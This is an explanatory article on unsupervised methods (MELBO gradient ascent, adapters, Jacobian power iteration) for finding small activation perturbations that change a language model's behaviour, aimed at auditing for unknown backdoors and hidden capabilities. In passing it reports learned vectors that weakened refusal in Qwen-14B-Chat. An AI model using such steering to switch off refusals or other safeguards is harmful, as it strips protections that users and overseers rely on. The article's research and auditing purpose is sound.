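# Finding small perturbations that strongly change a network's later-layer activations

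## What the search looks for, and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal workings of a neural network produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as going beyond observing what a model outputs. In one family of methods, a researcher adds a small vector to the numbers passing through an early layer of a language model, measures how much the numbers at a later layer change, and uses an optimiser to search for the vectors that change them most. The search uses no labels, and the researcher doesn't have to name a behaviour beforehand. In April 2024, Mack and Turner posed this problem for language models in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. They abbreviated the problem's name to MELBO, which people now also use for Mack and Turner's method of solving it.

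### Adding a vector and reading the change

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the usual architecture for such models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so every token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, that all the layers read from and add to. The model predicts the next token from the final state of this stream. The numbers in the vector at each layer are that layer's activations. In GPT-2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vector has 1,600 entries.

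Because layers change the stream only by adding to it, an experimenter can change it the same way. A steering vector is a fixed vector added at one layer to change what the model does. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made one by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and multiplying the difference by a chosen factor. Adding it to the stream while the model processed other text made the completions more affectionate without changing the model's weights. At the best layer, a steering vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned the topic from about 2% to over 90%.

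In the search, the vector is the unknown. Call it $\theta$. The experimenter adds it at the source layer and measures its effect at the target layer, further up the stack. Write $h_t(\theta)$ for the target-layer activations with $\theta$ in place and $h_t(0)$ for the activations without it. The downstream change is

$$\Delta(\theta) = h_t(\theta) - h_t(0),$$

and the general problem is

$$\text{maximise } \lVert \Delta(\theta) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta \rVert = R.$$

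The double bars mean Euclidean length, and $R$ is the perturbation size. Without the constraint, the problem would have no interesting answer, because a long enough vector overwhelms whatever the model was computing. The perturbation produces a separate difference at every token position of every prompt, so the objective has to combine these differences into one number. Mack and Turner use an adjustable formula for this.

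One part of $\Delta(\theta)$ comes for free. The stream carries $\theta$ itself up to the target layer, so

$$\Delta(\theta) = \theta + \sum_{\ell} \big(\text{change in what layer } \ell \text{ adds}\big),$$

where the sum runs over the layers in between. If none of those layers responded to $\theta$, the downstream change would simply be $\theta$, with length $R$. What the search is after is the response of the layers.

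The search measures changes at an intermediate layer rather than at the model's output because of Mack and Turner's guess about how transformers write text. They suppose that early layers compute simple meaningful elements, middle layers turn these into something like a plan, and the last layers turn the plan into particular tokens. If this is roughly right, a perturbation at an early layer could switch the model to a different plan, and the switch should be detectable before the last layers produce tokens.

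### Why most directions do little

The search needs an optimiser, rather than random vectors of length $R$, because trained networks tend to damp random disturbances. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) call this property noise stability in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. They injected Gaussian noise at the input of one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and scaled the noise to 10% of the length of that layer's normal input. The relative error (the length of the change divided by the length of the undisturbed activations) shrank rapidly through the layers above.

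The mathematics for a single linear layer shows why noise can fade while real signals get through. A matrix $M$ stretches some input directions more than others. Its right singular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are orthogonal input directions, ranked by how much $M$ stretches each of them, and the stretch factors $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are its singular values. A random vector of length $R$ in $d$ dimensions spreads itself evenly over all these directions. The output therefore has a mean squared length of

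$$R^2 \, \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}{d},$$

whereas a vector of the same length along $v_1$ comes out with squared length $R^2\sigma_1^2$. For an invented example, take 1,600 dimensions, with ten singular values equal to 10 and all the others equal to 0.5. A random vector comes out at about 0.93 times its original length, and the best vector at 10 times.

Arora and colleagues put the same point in terms of signal and noise. For Gaussian noise scaled to the length of the input $x$, they prove that the mean squared relative error after the matrix is exactly

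$$\frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2 \, \lVert x \rVert^2}{\lVert M x \rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert M \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values. This error is small when $x$ lies along strongly stretched directions. It can never fall below $\lVert M \rVert_F^2 / \sigma_1^2$, which is itself small only when a few directions receive most of the stretching. So noise stability and the existence of a few very sensitive directions go together, at least in the linear case, and it's the sensitive directions that the search tries to find.

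The layers between source and target are not linear, so no single matrix describes them. For a very small $\theta$, though, they act almost like one:

$$\Delta(\theta) \approx J\theta.$$

The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the target-layer activations with respect to the source-layer activations. As $R$ shrinks towards zero, the general problem has the known solution $\theta = R\,v_1$, where $v_1$ is the top right singular vector of $J$. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use the top few right singular vectors for steering. This linear approximation may not hold for perturbations large enough to change what a model writes, so there are also methods that work with the full nonlinear $\Delta(\theta)$.

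High-dimensional geometry makes random vectors even less useful. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any particular direction is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. For GPT-2-XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, that is 1/40, so a random vector would need a length of about 40 to have a component of length 1 along the direction of interest, and nearly all of the vector would lie in other directions. Mack and Turner point out that this holds even if a model has many important directions, because there can be far more unimportant ones. In their experiments, when random vectors of the same length as the interesting learned ones changed the output at all, they mostly made the model rephrase its normal answer. Mack and Turner describe this as a subjective impression, but their notebooks include a random-vector baseline that readers can use to check it.

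The image-classifier result does not automatically carry over to language models, because the network in the 2018 experiment has no residual stream. In a transformer, $\theta$ itself persists and only the response to it can be weak. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gives more direct evidence. It moves in steps from one real activation to another, just after the first layer, and measures how the output changes. In trained models, the output hardly changes over a whole region and then shifts sharply at the region's edge. Randomly initialised models have no such regions, and the edges grow sharper with more training and larger models. An activation plateau is a region around a real activation where perturbations barely change later layers. This evidence supports the general picture of damping, but it comes from paths between real activations and does not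 test random directions as such.

Some newer work on transformers uses "noise stability" with another meaning. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) defines it as $\mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)]$, the average product of a model's outputs on two correlated Gaussian inputs, with noise on every input coordinate at once. It measures how simple the model's function is, not how a disturbance changes from one layer to the next.

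### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

None of this yet gives a reason to expect that a sensitive direction means anything. The reason people do expect it comes from a common view of how networks represent information: a feature, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations as a sum

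$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. On this view, adding a vector along $W_i$ turns feature $i$ up. What exactly should count as a feature is less clear. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and don't commit firmly to any of them.

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but exponentially many that are almost orthogonal. Superposition means using these extra directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two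 pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active as well. Nonlinear steps in the network can filter out this false activity.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows why the filtering matters with the case of two features sharing a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Superposition also complicates the perturbation search, because an orthogonal list of directions, such as the right singular vectors of a Jacobian, has at most $d$ members and so can't match a larger set of overlapping features one for one.

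Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known tool for pulling features out of superposition. An SAE is a small network that takes in an activation vector $a$ and rebuilds it from a learned dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i.$$

The dictionary usually has many more directions than $a$ has dimensions, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many nonzero $f_i$, so a few active entries describe each activation. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, SAEs were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

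Like the perturbation search, SAE training needs no labels, but the two optimise different things. An SAE's objective concerns the activations that occur in its training data and has no term for what later layers do with them. Shi and colleagues note that a feature people can describe well in words need not be one the network uses. They also report that on several standard evaluations, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones, which is a reason to be careful about SAE scores.

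### What people want from the search

If someone already knows which behaviour they are after, there are simpler ways to get a steering vector. The standard one is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It starts from hundreds of labelled pairs of prompts, where one member of each pair shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at a chosen layer,

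$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big),$$

and the experimenter adds it at all token positions after the prompt. Averaging over many varied pairs removes much of the noise that a single pair like "Love" and "Hate" would leave in.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes CAA's uneven results across behaviours to how consistent the pairs are. Steering works better when the pairs' individual activation differences point in nearly the same direction as their average. Variation in their lengths seems to matter much less. A more basic limit is that somebody has to think of the behaviour and write examples of it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on SAE features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that people usually build steering vectors for behaviours they have picked in advance, whereas dictionary features come from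 unsupervised training.

Mack and Turner want a search for auditing models that needs neither a list of behaviours nor a large body of text. A model may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to some rare trigger, and the auditor may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. When a model fails a capability test, it is also hard to tell whether the model lacks the capability or the tester hasn't found the right prompt. Auditors could look through a set of vectors that each push the model into a different mode of behaviour, and they could learn these vectors from a handful of prompts, or even one. The results could also help with supervised steering by showing which behaviours are available before anyone collects a large set of labelled pairs.

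Mack and Turner also hope the search will find directions that SAEs miss. Keeping a direction that is hardly ever active in the training data does little to reduce an SAE's training loss, even if that direction would matter a lot in some unusual situation. A search based on downstream effect doesn't depend on how often a direction is active. However, Mack and Turner note that a model might compute, even on ordinary text, features that track whether its input is unusual, and an SAE could pick those up. They leave this question open. Their approach also assumes that a direction with an unusually large effect must be one the network really uses, which other researchers have disputed.

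Mack and Turner define MELBO as having three aims. First, a perturbation should generalise, so that a vector learned on one prompt produces a recognisable behaviour on others and an auditor can tell a real mode of the model from a one-off string of odd text. Second, the vectors together should cover a wide range of behaviours, including ones nobody anticipated. Third, the vectors should help detect anomalies. Auditors would learn a large set of them before release, then watch for activations resembling any of them during use and examine the matching behaviour more closely. In their 2024 work, Mack and Turner made some attempt to test generalisation and coverage and left anomaly detection for later. They call all three aims promises rather than guarantees, and say that a method has to deliver some generalisation and diversity to justify the computation it requires.

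## Finding directions by gradient ascent

Mack and Turner's 2024 method starts from a random vector $\theta$ of length $R$ and adjusts it in small steps along the gradient of the downstream change, keeping the model's weights fixed. In their main experiments, Mack and Turner learned dozens of vectors from a single prompt, using a separate optimisation run for each.

### The objective

Write $\Delta_{ij}(\theta)$ for the downstream change at position $j$ of prompt $i$. Mack and Turner maximise

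$$F(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{j \in I_i} \lVert \Delta_{ij}(\theta) \rVert^{p} \Big)^{1/q} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta \rVert = R,$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $I_i$ is the set of positions that count in prompt $i$. By default all positions count, though Mack and Turner sometimes found it useful to count only the last few, just before the model's reply begins. The vector itself goes in everywhere. Mack confirmed in a comment on the post that the experiments always applied it at every token.

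The exponent $p$ controls how the change spreads over the tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and one vector changes their activations by 3 and 4 while another changes them by 5 and 0. With $p = 2$, both vectors score 25. With $p = 4$, the first scores $81 + 256 = 337$ and the second scores 625, so the search favours the vector that puts all its effect on one token. As $p$ grows, the score depends increasingly on the largest change. Mack and Turner recommend 2 or 4, because larger values tended to give vectors that either did nothing meaningful or produced gibberish.

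A large $p$ can make the search hard to start. A random vector usually has little effect, and raising a small change to a high power leaves the objective nearly flat. With $p = 4$, if the change at a single position has length $d = 0.1$, the derivative of $d^4$ with respect to $d$ is only $4 \times 0.1^3 = 0.004$. The exponent $1/q$ can undo this, since with $q = p = 4$ the objective becomes $d$, whose derivative is 1. Mack and Turner recommend either $q = 1$ or $q = p$, and they found that $q = p$ sometimes helps when $p$ is large and $R$ is moderate.

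With one prompt, $q$ cannot change which vector is best, because taking a root preserves the order of the scores. It only changes how steep the objective is during the ascent. With several prompts, $q$ also changes their relative weight. For example, suppose $p = 4$ and there are two prompts, each with one counted position, where the changes have lengths 1 and 10. With $q = 1$, the prompts contribute 1 and 10,000, so the second accounts for almost all of the objective, whereas with $q = 4$ they contribute 1 and 10.

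The objective also counts the part of the change that comes for free. If $r$ is the response of the layers in between at some position, the squared change there is

$$\lVert \theta + r \rVert^2 = R^2 + 2\,\theta \cdot r + \lVert r \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the search. When two responses have equal length, the middle term gives a higher score to the one that reinforces $\theta$ than to the one that cancels it.

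### The ascent, step by step

The procedure for one prompt is as follows.

1. Run the model without any perturbation and store the target-layer activations.
2. Draw a random vector $\theta$ and scale it to length $R$.
3. Add $\theta$ to the residual stream at the source layer, run the model up to the target layer, and compute $F(\theta)$.
4. Compute the gradient $g$ of $F$ with respect to $\theta$ by backpropagation, and remove the part of $g$ that points along $\theta$, since that part would only change the length.
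5. Take a step, scale $\theta$ back to length $R$, and return to step 3 until the objective stops rising.
6. Save $\theta$ and start again from a new random vector.

The search can stop only where the gradient left after step 4 is zero, which means that $g$ points along $\theta$. This is a stationary point of the objective on the sphere. It may not be the best point on the sphere, and for a deep network nobody can check whether it is.

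For step 5, Mack and Turner chose an optimiser called AMSGrad over Adam, the more usual choice. Adam keeps two running averages for each entry of $\theta$: $m$, the average of recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. It then moves that entry by

$$\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives entries with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. It can also cause trouble near a maximum. Suppose the gradient for one entry is around 10 early on and settles at around 0.1 close to the top. Early in the run Adam's step is about $\eta \times 10/10 = \eta$. Once $v$ has adjusted, the step is $\eta \times 0.1/0.1$, which is still $\eta$, so the vector can keep jumping back and forth over the maximum.

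*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) introduced AMSGrad, which replaces $v$ with the largest value it has had so far. In the example, this keeps the divisor at 10 and shrinks the late step to $\eta/100$. Mack and Turner report that at larger values of $R$, Adam's training curves oscillated and did not converge, which is the kind of behaviour AMSGrad would prevent. Plain gradient ascent with momentum converged, but its curves were very noisy.

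This practical finding has only loose theoretical support. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* proves its performance bound for AMSGrad on convex problems, but the perturbation objective isn't convex. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) notes that Adam still seems to be more widely used despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. It also cites an analysis of Adam on a class of polynomials, where Adam's settings determine whether it converges, spikes or oscillates. A different learning rate or averaging window might therefore have made Adam work here too.

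### A two-dimensional example

An invented case with two dimensions shows what can happen on the sphere. Let

$$\Delta(\theta) = (2\theta_1,\ \theta_2^3).$$

Moving along the first axis produces a change proportional to the distance moved. The second axis has almost no effect when $\theta_2$ is small and a large effect when $\theta_2$ is large, somewhat like a direction that leads out of an activation plateau. At $R = 1$ the best direction is the first axis, with a change of 2, compared with 1 for the second axis. At $R = 2$ the second axis is best, with a change of 8, compared with 4 for the first.

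Gradient ascent at $R = 2$ doesn't always find the 8. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $\theta$ and the first axis, the squared change is

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 = 4R^2\cos^2\varphi + R^6 \sin^6\varphi .$$

Between the axes, the derivative is zero where $\sin^2\varphi = 2/(\sqrt{3}\,R^2)$. This is the lowest point between the two axes, and for $R = 2$ it is at $\varphi \approx 32.5°$. An ascent that starts closer to the first axis than this converges to that axis and stops at 4, which happens about 36% of the time if the starting angle is uniformly random. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

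| $R$ | Change along first axis | Change along second axis | Starting angles that end at the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | all |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | below about 63.6° |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | below about 32.5° |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | below about 15.6° |

At $R = 1.2$ the search can already stop at the second axis, although it is the worse of the two. So both the starting point and the perturbation size affect which vector the search returns, and a vector returned at one size may not be a stationary point at another.

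Gradient ascent can reach different stationary points from different random starts, and Mack and Turner make use of this. They hope that these points correspond to different behaviours of the model, so that repeated runs give a varied collection. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the lengths of the changes in activations, not on what the model goes on to write.

The example also shows that a search using only derivatives at $\theta = 0$ can miss a direction. The first derivative along the second axis is zero there, so the Jacobian doesn't detect that axis. Mack tried a derivative-based shortcut on Qwen-1.8B, a small language model, using one prompt, $p = 2$ and $q = 1$. He computed the first few eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) around $\theta = 0$, but none had an interesting effect at any length. He concluded that full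 gradient ascent was probably necessary.

He said he hadn't tried the singular vectors of the Jacobian, but with these settings the two should be the same thing. Near zero the objective is approximately

$$F(\theta) \approx \sum_j \lVert J_j\theta \rVert^2 = \theta^\top \Big(\sum_j J_j^\top J_j\Big)\theta,$$

where $J_j$ is the Jacobian for position $j$. The eigenvectors of the matrix in the middle are the right singular vectors of all the $J_j$ stacked on top of one another. The negative result therefore counts against those singular vectors as well, though it is a single informal trial on one small model.

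### Keeping the vectors apart

Random restarts can waste a lot of computation by finding the same vector again. Mack and Turner avoid this by keeping each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones, which the code can enforce by subtracting any component along them. In the two-dimensional example at $R = 2$, if the first run ended at the first axis, the second run would have to end at the second axis, where the change is 8. Mack and Turner treat the constraint as optional, but found it useful for getting diverse vectors efficiently, especially in larger models such as Qwen-14B.

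Directions that are orthogonal at the source layer can still have similar effects at the target layer. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal unit vectors, where perturbing along $a$ has a strong effect and perturbing along $b$ has none. The vectors $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ are orthogonal, but each has a component of about 0.71 along $a$, so both could trigger the same behaviour.

In practice, orthogonal vectors can cause similar downstream changes. In response to a reader's question, Mack and Turner compared the changes caused by two orthogonal vectors that had both weakened refusal in Qwen-14B-Chat. The cosine similarity between the changes was 0.52 over all token positions and 0.87 over the last part of the prompt, just before the reply. The average over all pairs of learned vectors was 0.25, whereas unrelated random vectors would give a value close to zero.

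A later experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat deliberately searched for such duplicates using gradient descent. Starting from one learned vector, it found hundreds of others that were orthogonal to it and to each other but had the same effect at the target layer, although they had to be much longer than the original. Many source-layer directions can evidently have much the same effect on later layers, so the number of orthogonal vectors in a collection is a poor guide to the number of behaviours it covers.

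A more direct approach would be to require differences at the target layer. One proposal is to penalise the cosine similarity between the downstream changes, without restricting how similar the vectors themselves are. Another, suggested by a reader, is to learn all the vectors at once and maximise the distances between their effects. The same reader noted that a set of vectors that each produced a different kind of gibberish could score very well, and suggested adding a term to keep the activations each vector produces close to the unperturbed ones.

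Training vectors in sequence is also slow, because each run can start only after the previous ones finish. Mack later wrote that a newer algorithm, which learns many vectors in parallel, was so much more efficient that generating text with the vectors had become slower than training them.

### What a replication found about the settings

Mack and Turner adjusted the settings by hand, so it matters whether others can get the method to work on another model. Two participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research, tried this in a four-day project in 2024. Their write-up, *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, describes training 128 vectors on one prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Several had recognisable effects, such as making the model answer in German or Vietnamese, but none reproduced Mack and Turner's Minecraft vector. Both participants were new to the field and warn readers to expect errors.

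They placed the source layer about a quarter of the way up the model and the target layer about three quarters of the way up, which worked fairly well. Choosing layers by fraction of depth avoids a problem with Mack and Turner's defaults, which are layer 8 and the layer eight below the top. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so both defaults would be the same layer.

Finding a good $R$ took them longer. Mack had suggested automating the choice by training a few vectors at each value of $R$, turning the resulting completions into sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text), and measuring how much these vary. He guessed that the variation would stay near zero for small $R$ and then rise sharply at some threshold. The best $R$ would be at this threshold, and beyond it the text would be incoherent.

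In the replication, the diversity score instead peaked at an $R$ of about 0.7 (the write-up gives both 0.7 and 0.75) and fell sharply on either side. The two participants had already picked a value close to this by reading the outputs. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether the completions were comprehensible. The share of comprehensible completions began to drop above $R = 0.55$, and by about 0.9 the output was mostly nonsense. The usable range was therefore narrow, and some of the output was already incoherent at the diversity peak.

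When they extended the sweep to $R = 32$, the diversity score stayed near 0.1 for all $R$ above 1, although they had expected noisier text to be more diverse. They attribute the low scores to always generating the most likely next token, which makes a heavily perturbed model repeat itself, and to the embedding model treating repetitive texts as similar to one another. If they are right, the fall after the peak depends on how they generated and compared the text, and sampling with some randomness might have produced the hockey stick. Measuring the variance of the embeddings instead of their cosine similarity made little difference.

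The score is also unclear. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* defines it as the mean cosine similarity between completions, which would be high when the completions are alike, but the explanation for the fall only makes sense if a high score means they differ. The agreement between the peak and the participants' own choice of $R$ is still useful, but it comes from one small model and mainly one prompt.

### Adapters in place of a fixed vector

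A steering vector pushes every token position in the same direction. Mack and Turner suspected that some behaviours need different pushes at different positions, and that the model's activations may already contain the information about which to apply. They therefore tried a variant that learns a small change to the weights at the source layer.

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward part, or MLP, which computes a vector of hidden activations $a_j$ at position $j$ and adds $W a_j$ to the residual stream, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. The variant replaces $W$ with

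$$W' = W + R\,\Omega_B \Omega_A^\top .$$

The matrices $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$ each have only $r$ columns, all unit-norm. Together they form a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a common way to modify a large weight matrix with few new parameters. The optimiser still maximises $F$, but now over $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$.

With $r = 1$, both matrices are single columns $\omega_A$ and $\omega_B$, and the adapter adds

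$$R\,(\omega_A \cdot a_j)\,\omega_B$$

to the stream at position $j$. The direction $\omega_B$ is the same everywhere, but its strength, and even its sign, depends on the hidden activations. With more columns the direction can vary from token to token as well. $R$ is then only a scale factor and no longer the length of the perturbation, which varies with $a_j$.

One adapter, trained on an arithmetic prompt, made the model reason step by step in Portuguese. It had the same effect on other instances of the task, but the model's arithmetic mistakes varied with the numbers in the prompt. Mack and Turner's preliminary impression was that adapters generalised less coherently than fixed vectors, which they did not find very surprising. A fixed vector adds the same perturbation whatever the input. An adapter has more parameters and can respond to details of the training prompt, so one with a large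 effect on that prompt may behave rather differently on another.

Adapters are also harder to interpret than steering vectors. If features are directions, a steering vector may represent a single feature, whereas an adapter may use a different feature at every token. Mack and Turner suggest penalising adapters that change many positions at the source layer, which would leave fewer directions to interpret.

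### Training on the output instead

Another option is to maximise the change in the model's predictions instead of the change in a target layer's activations. In a later project, the researcher attached a rank-2 adapter to each of the 48 layers of Qwen1.5-14B and trained the adapters together to maximise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapted model's next-token probabilities and the original model's. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

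This objective has an easy and useless solution. The first attempts collapsed into gibberish, because a model can get far from its original predictions by spreading probability evenly over many tokens. The researcher added a second term to the loss, the negative log-probability of a token $y$ sampled from the adapted model's own predictions $Q$. On average this equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[-\log Q(y)\big] = -\sum_y Q(y)\log Q(y),$$

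which is the entropy of $Q$. Keeping it low favours confident predictions, so the model has to be both different and sure of itself. MELBO has no such term and relies on a suitable $R$ to keep the text fluent.

Training took one pass over 384 prompts, compared with the single prompt in Mack and Turner's experiments. The prompts set up scenes, such as friends talking late at night, to draw the model away from its usual assistant manner. The researcher repeated the procedure 20 times, then tried to reduce each result to a set of steering vectors, one per layer. Each vector was the average difference between that layer's activations with and without the adapters, much as CAA averages over its pairs of prompts.

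To see how much of the behaviour survived, the researcher ran both versions on 96 new prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, write six summaries of how each version differed from the original model. A score based on the best matches between the two sets of summaries ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated sets would score. The new prompts also reused the scenarios from training.

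The researcher counted the top five of the 20 as linear and interpretable. Three were cleanly steerable: one made the model ask follow-up questions, one made it preachier, and one made it more empathetic. The fourth seemed to add an extra character to the conversation. With its sign reversed, it reliably produced alliterative, poetic text, so it may combine two directions. The fifth made the model present itself as an AI more often, but it did not generalise well.

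Fixed vectors could not reproduce some other behaviours. One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but its averaged vectors scored 0.80 and could not reproduce the rudeness. Averaging keeps only the part of the change that is common to all inputs, and that part was evidently not enough to make the model rude. A search restricted to fixed vectors could miss such behaviours no matter how well its optimiser worked.

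## Finding directions from the Jacobian's singular vectors

Gradient ascent needs a separate run for every vector, and its result depends on the starting point. When the perturbation is small enough, the layers between source and target act like a single matrix, the Jacobian. Its top singular vectors are the directions that change the target activations most, and computing them doesn't require a separate run for each or depend on a choice of starting point. These directions are only reliable close to the unperturbed activations.

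### The linear version of the problem

With $\Delta(\theta) \approx J\theta$, the search becomes

$$\text{maximise } \lVert J\theta \rVert^2 = \theta^\top J^\top J\,\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta \rVert = R.$$

To solve it, write $\theta$ as a mixture of the right singular vectors, $\theta = R\sum_i c_i v_i$ with $\sum_i c_i^2 = 1$. The matrix stretches each $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and sends different ones to orthogonal outputs, so

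$$\lVert J\theta \rVert^2 = R^2 \sum_i \sigma_i^2 c_i^2 .$$

The sum is a weighted average of the squared singular values. Its maximum is $\sigma_1^2$, reached when all the weight is on $v_1$, so the solution is $R\,v_1$ or its negative. Among vectors orthogonal to $v_1$, the best direction is $v_2$ by the same argument, and so on. The top right singular vectors are therefore the linear counterpart of Mack and Turner's orthogonal MELBO vectors. As long as $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2$, every local maximum is a global maximum, and an ascent from almost any starting point ends in the direction $v_1$ or $-v_1$.

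$R$ only scales the answer, so the method returns the same direction at every perturbation size. In a real network, the direction that most changes later activations can depend on $R$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $\Delta(\theta) = (2\theta_1, \theta_2^3)$, the Jacobian at zero always selects the first axis. This is correct up to $R = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, where the two axes tie, but for larger $R$ the second axis produces the larger change.

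The linear problem also treats $\theta$ and $-\theta$ as equally good. Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion gives

$$\Delta(\pm\theta) \approx \pm J\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}B(\theta,\theta),$$

where $B$ collects the second derivatives. Reversing $\theta$ flips the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so in a real network the two signs can have quite different effects, and it's worth testing both.

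### Power iteration

The Jacobian is usually too big to compute in full. If the experimenter adds $\theta$ at every position of a 100-token prompt and measures the effect at all 100 positions, a model with 4,096 entries per position has a Jacobian of 409,600 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 1.7 billion numbers. Power iteration finds the top right singular vector without computing the full matrix, using only two operations: multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and multiplying a vector by its transpose.

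A Jacobian-vector product, $Jw$, is the rate at which the target-layer activations $h_t$ change as the source-layer activations move along $w$. Ordinary backpropagation computes the vector-Jacobian product, $J^\top u$, which is the gradient of $u \cdot h_t$ with respect to the perturbation. Each round of power iteration takes a unit vector $w$, computes $Jw$, multiplies the result by $J^\top$, and rescales the new vector to length 1.

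To see why this works, write the starting vector as $w = \sum_i a_i v_i$. One round, before rescaling, turns it into

$$J^\top J w = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 a_i v_i,$$

and after $k$ rounds each coefficient has grown by a factor of $\sigma_i^{2k}$. The component along $v_1$ grows fastest and soon outweighs the rest. A random start almost always has some component along $v_1$, which is all the method needs.

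For a small example, take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and start from $w = (1, 0)$. The first round gives $Jw = (2, 0)$ and then $J^\top(2,0) = (4, 2)$, which rescales to $(0.894, 0.447)$. Rescaling doesn't affect the direction, so the second round can start from $(4,2)$. It gives $J(4,2) = (10, 2)$ and $J^\top(10,2) = (20, 12)$, which rescales to $(0.857, 0.514)$. The true top singular vector is $(0.851, 0.526)$.

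| Rounds | $w$ | Angle from $v_1$ | Length of $Jw$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 31.7° | 2.000 |
| 1 | (0.894, 0.447) | 5.2° | 2.280 |
| 2 | (0.857, 0.514) | 0.8° | 2.288 |
| Limit | (0.851, 0.526) | 0° | 2.288 |

The singular values here are about 2.288 and 0.874. Each round multiplies the unwanted component, relative to the wanted one, by $(0.874/2.288)^2 \approx 0.15$. Convergence is much slower when the top two singular values are close. If the second is 1% smaller than the first, halving the unwanted component takes about 35 rounds, but the two directions then have effects of nearly the same size.

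To find several vectors at once, block power iteration starts with several random orthogonal vectors and repeatedly applies $J^\top J$ to each. The algorithm makes them orthogonal again after every round, because otherwise they would all turn towards $v_1$. Their span converges to the span of the top singular vectors, but each vector may still be a mixture of those singular vectors. If the columns of $W$ are the block's vectors, diagonalising the small matrix $W^\top J^\top J W$ separates the mixtures. Including a few extra vectors in the iteration and discarding them at the end improves the accuracy of the lowest-ranked vectors that are kept.

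Libraries such as PyTorch compute $J^\top u$ directly, but computing $Jw$ requires a second backpropagation through the first. For fixed activations, $J^\top u$ is linear in $u$, so the derivative of $w \cdot (J^\top u)$ with respect to $u$ is $Jw$. *JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) approximates $Jw$ with less computation in an image generator by running the network with and without a small step $\epsilon w$ and dividing the difference by $\epsilon$. On the generator FLUX.1-schnell, this takes twice as long as a single forward pass. A complete round takes 4.2 times as long as a forward pass and raises memory use from 22 to 35 gigabytes.

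### Power Steering

Ayyub and Strand named their 2026 method Power Steering, after power iteration. For a prompt and a pair of layers, it works as follows.

1. Draw several random orthogonal vectors at the source layer.
2. Apply $J$ and then $J^\top$ to each of them.
3. Make the results orthogonal and rescale them, then return to step 2. About five rounds are enough in practice.
4. Separate the individual singular vectors within the block.
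5. Scale each vector to a chosen $R$ and add it to the residual stream while the model generates text.

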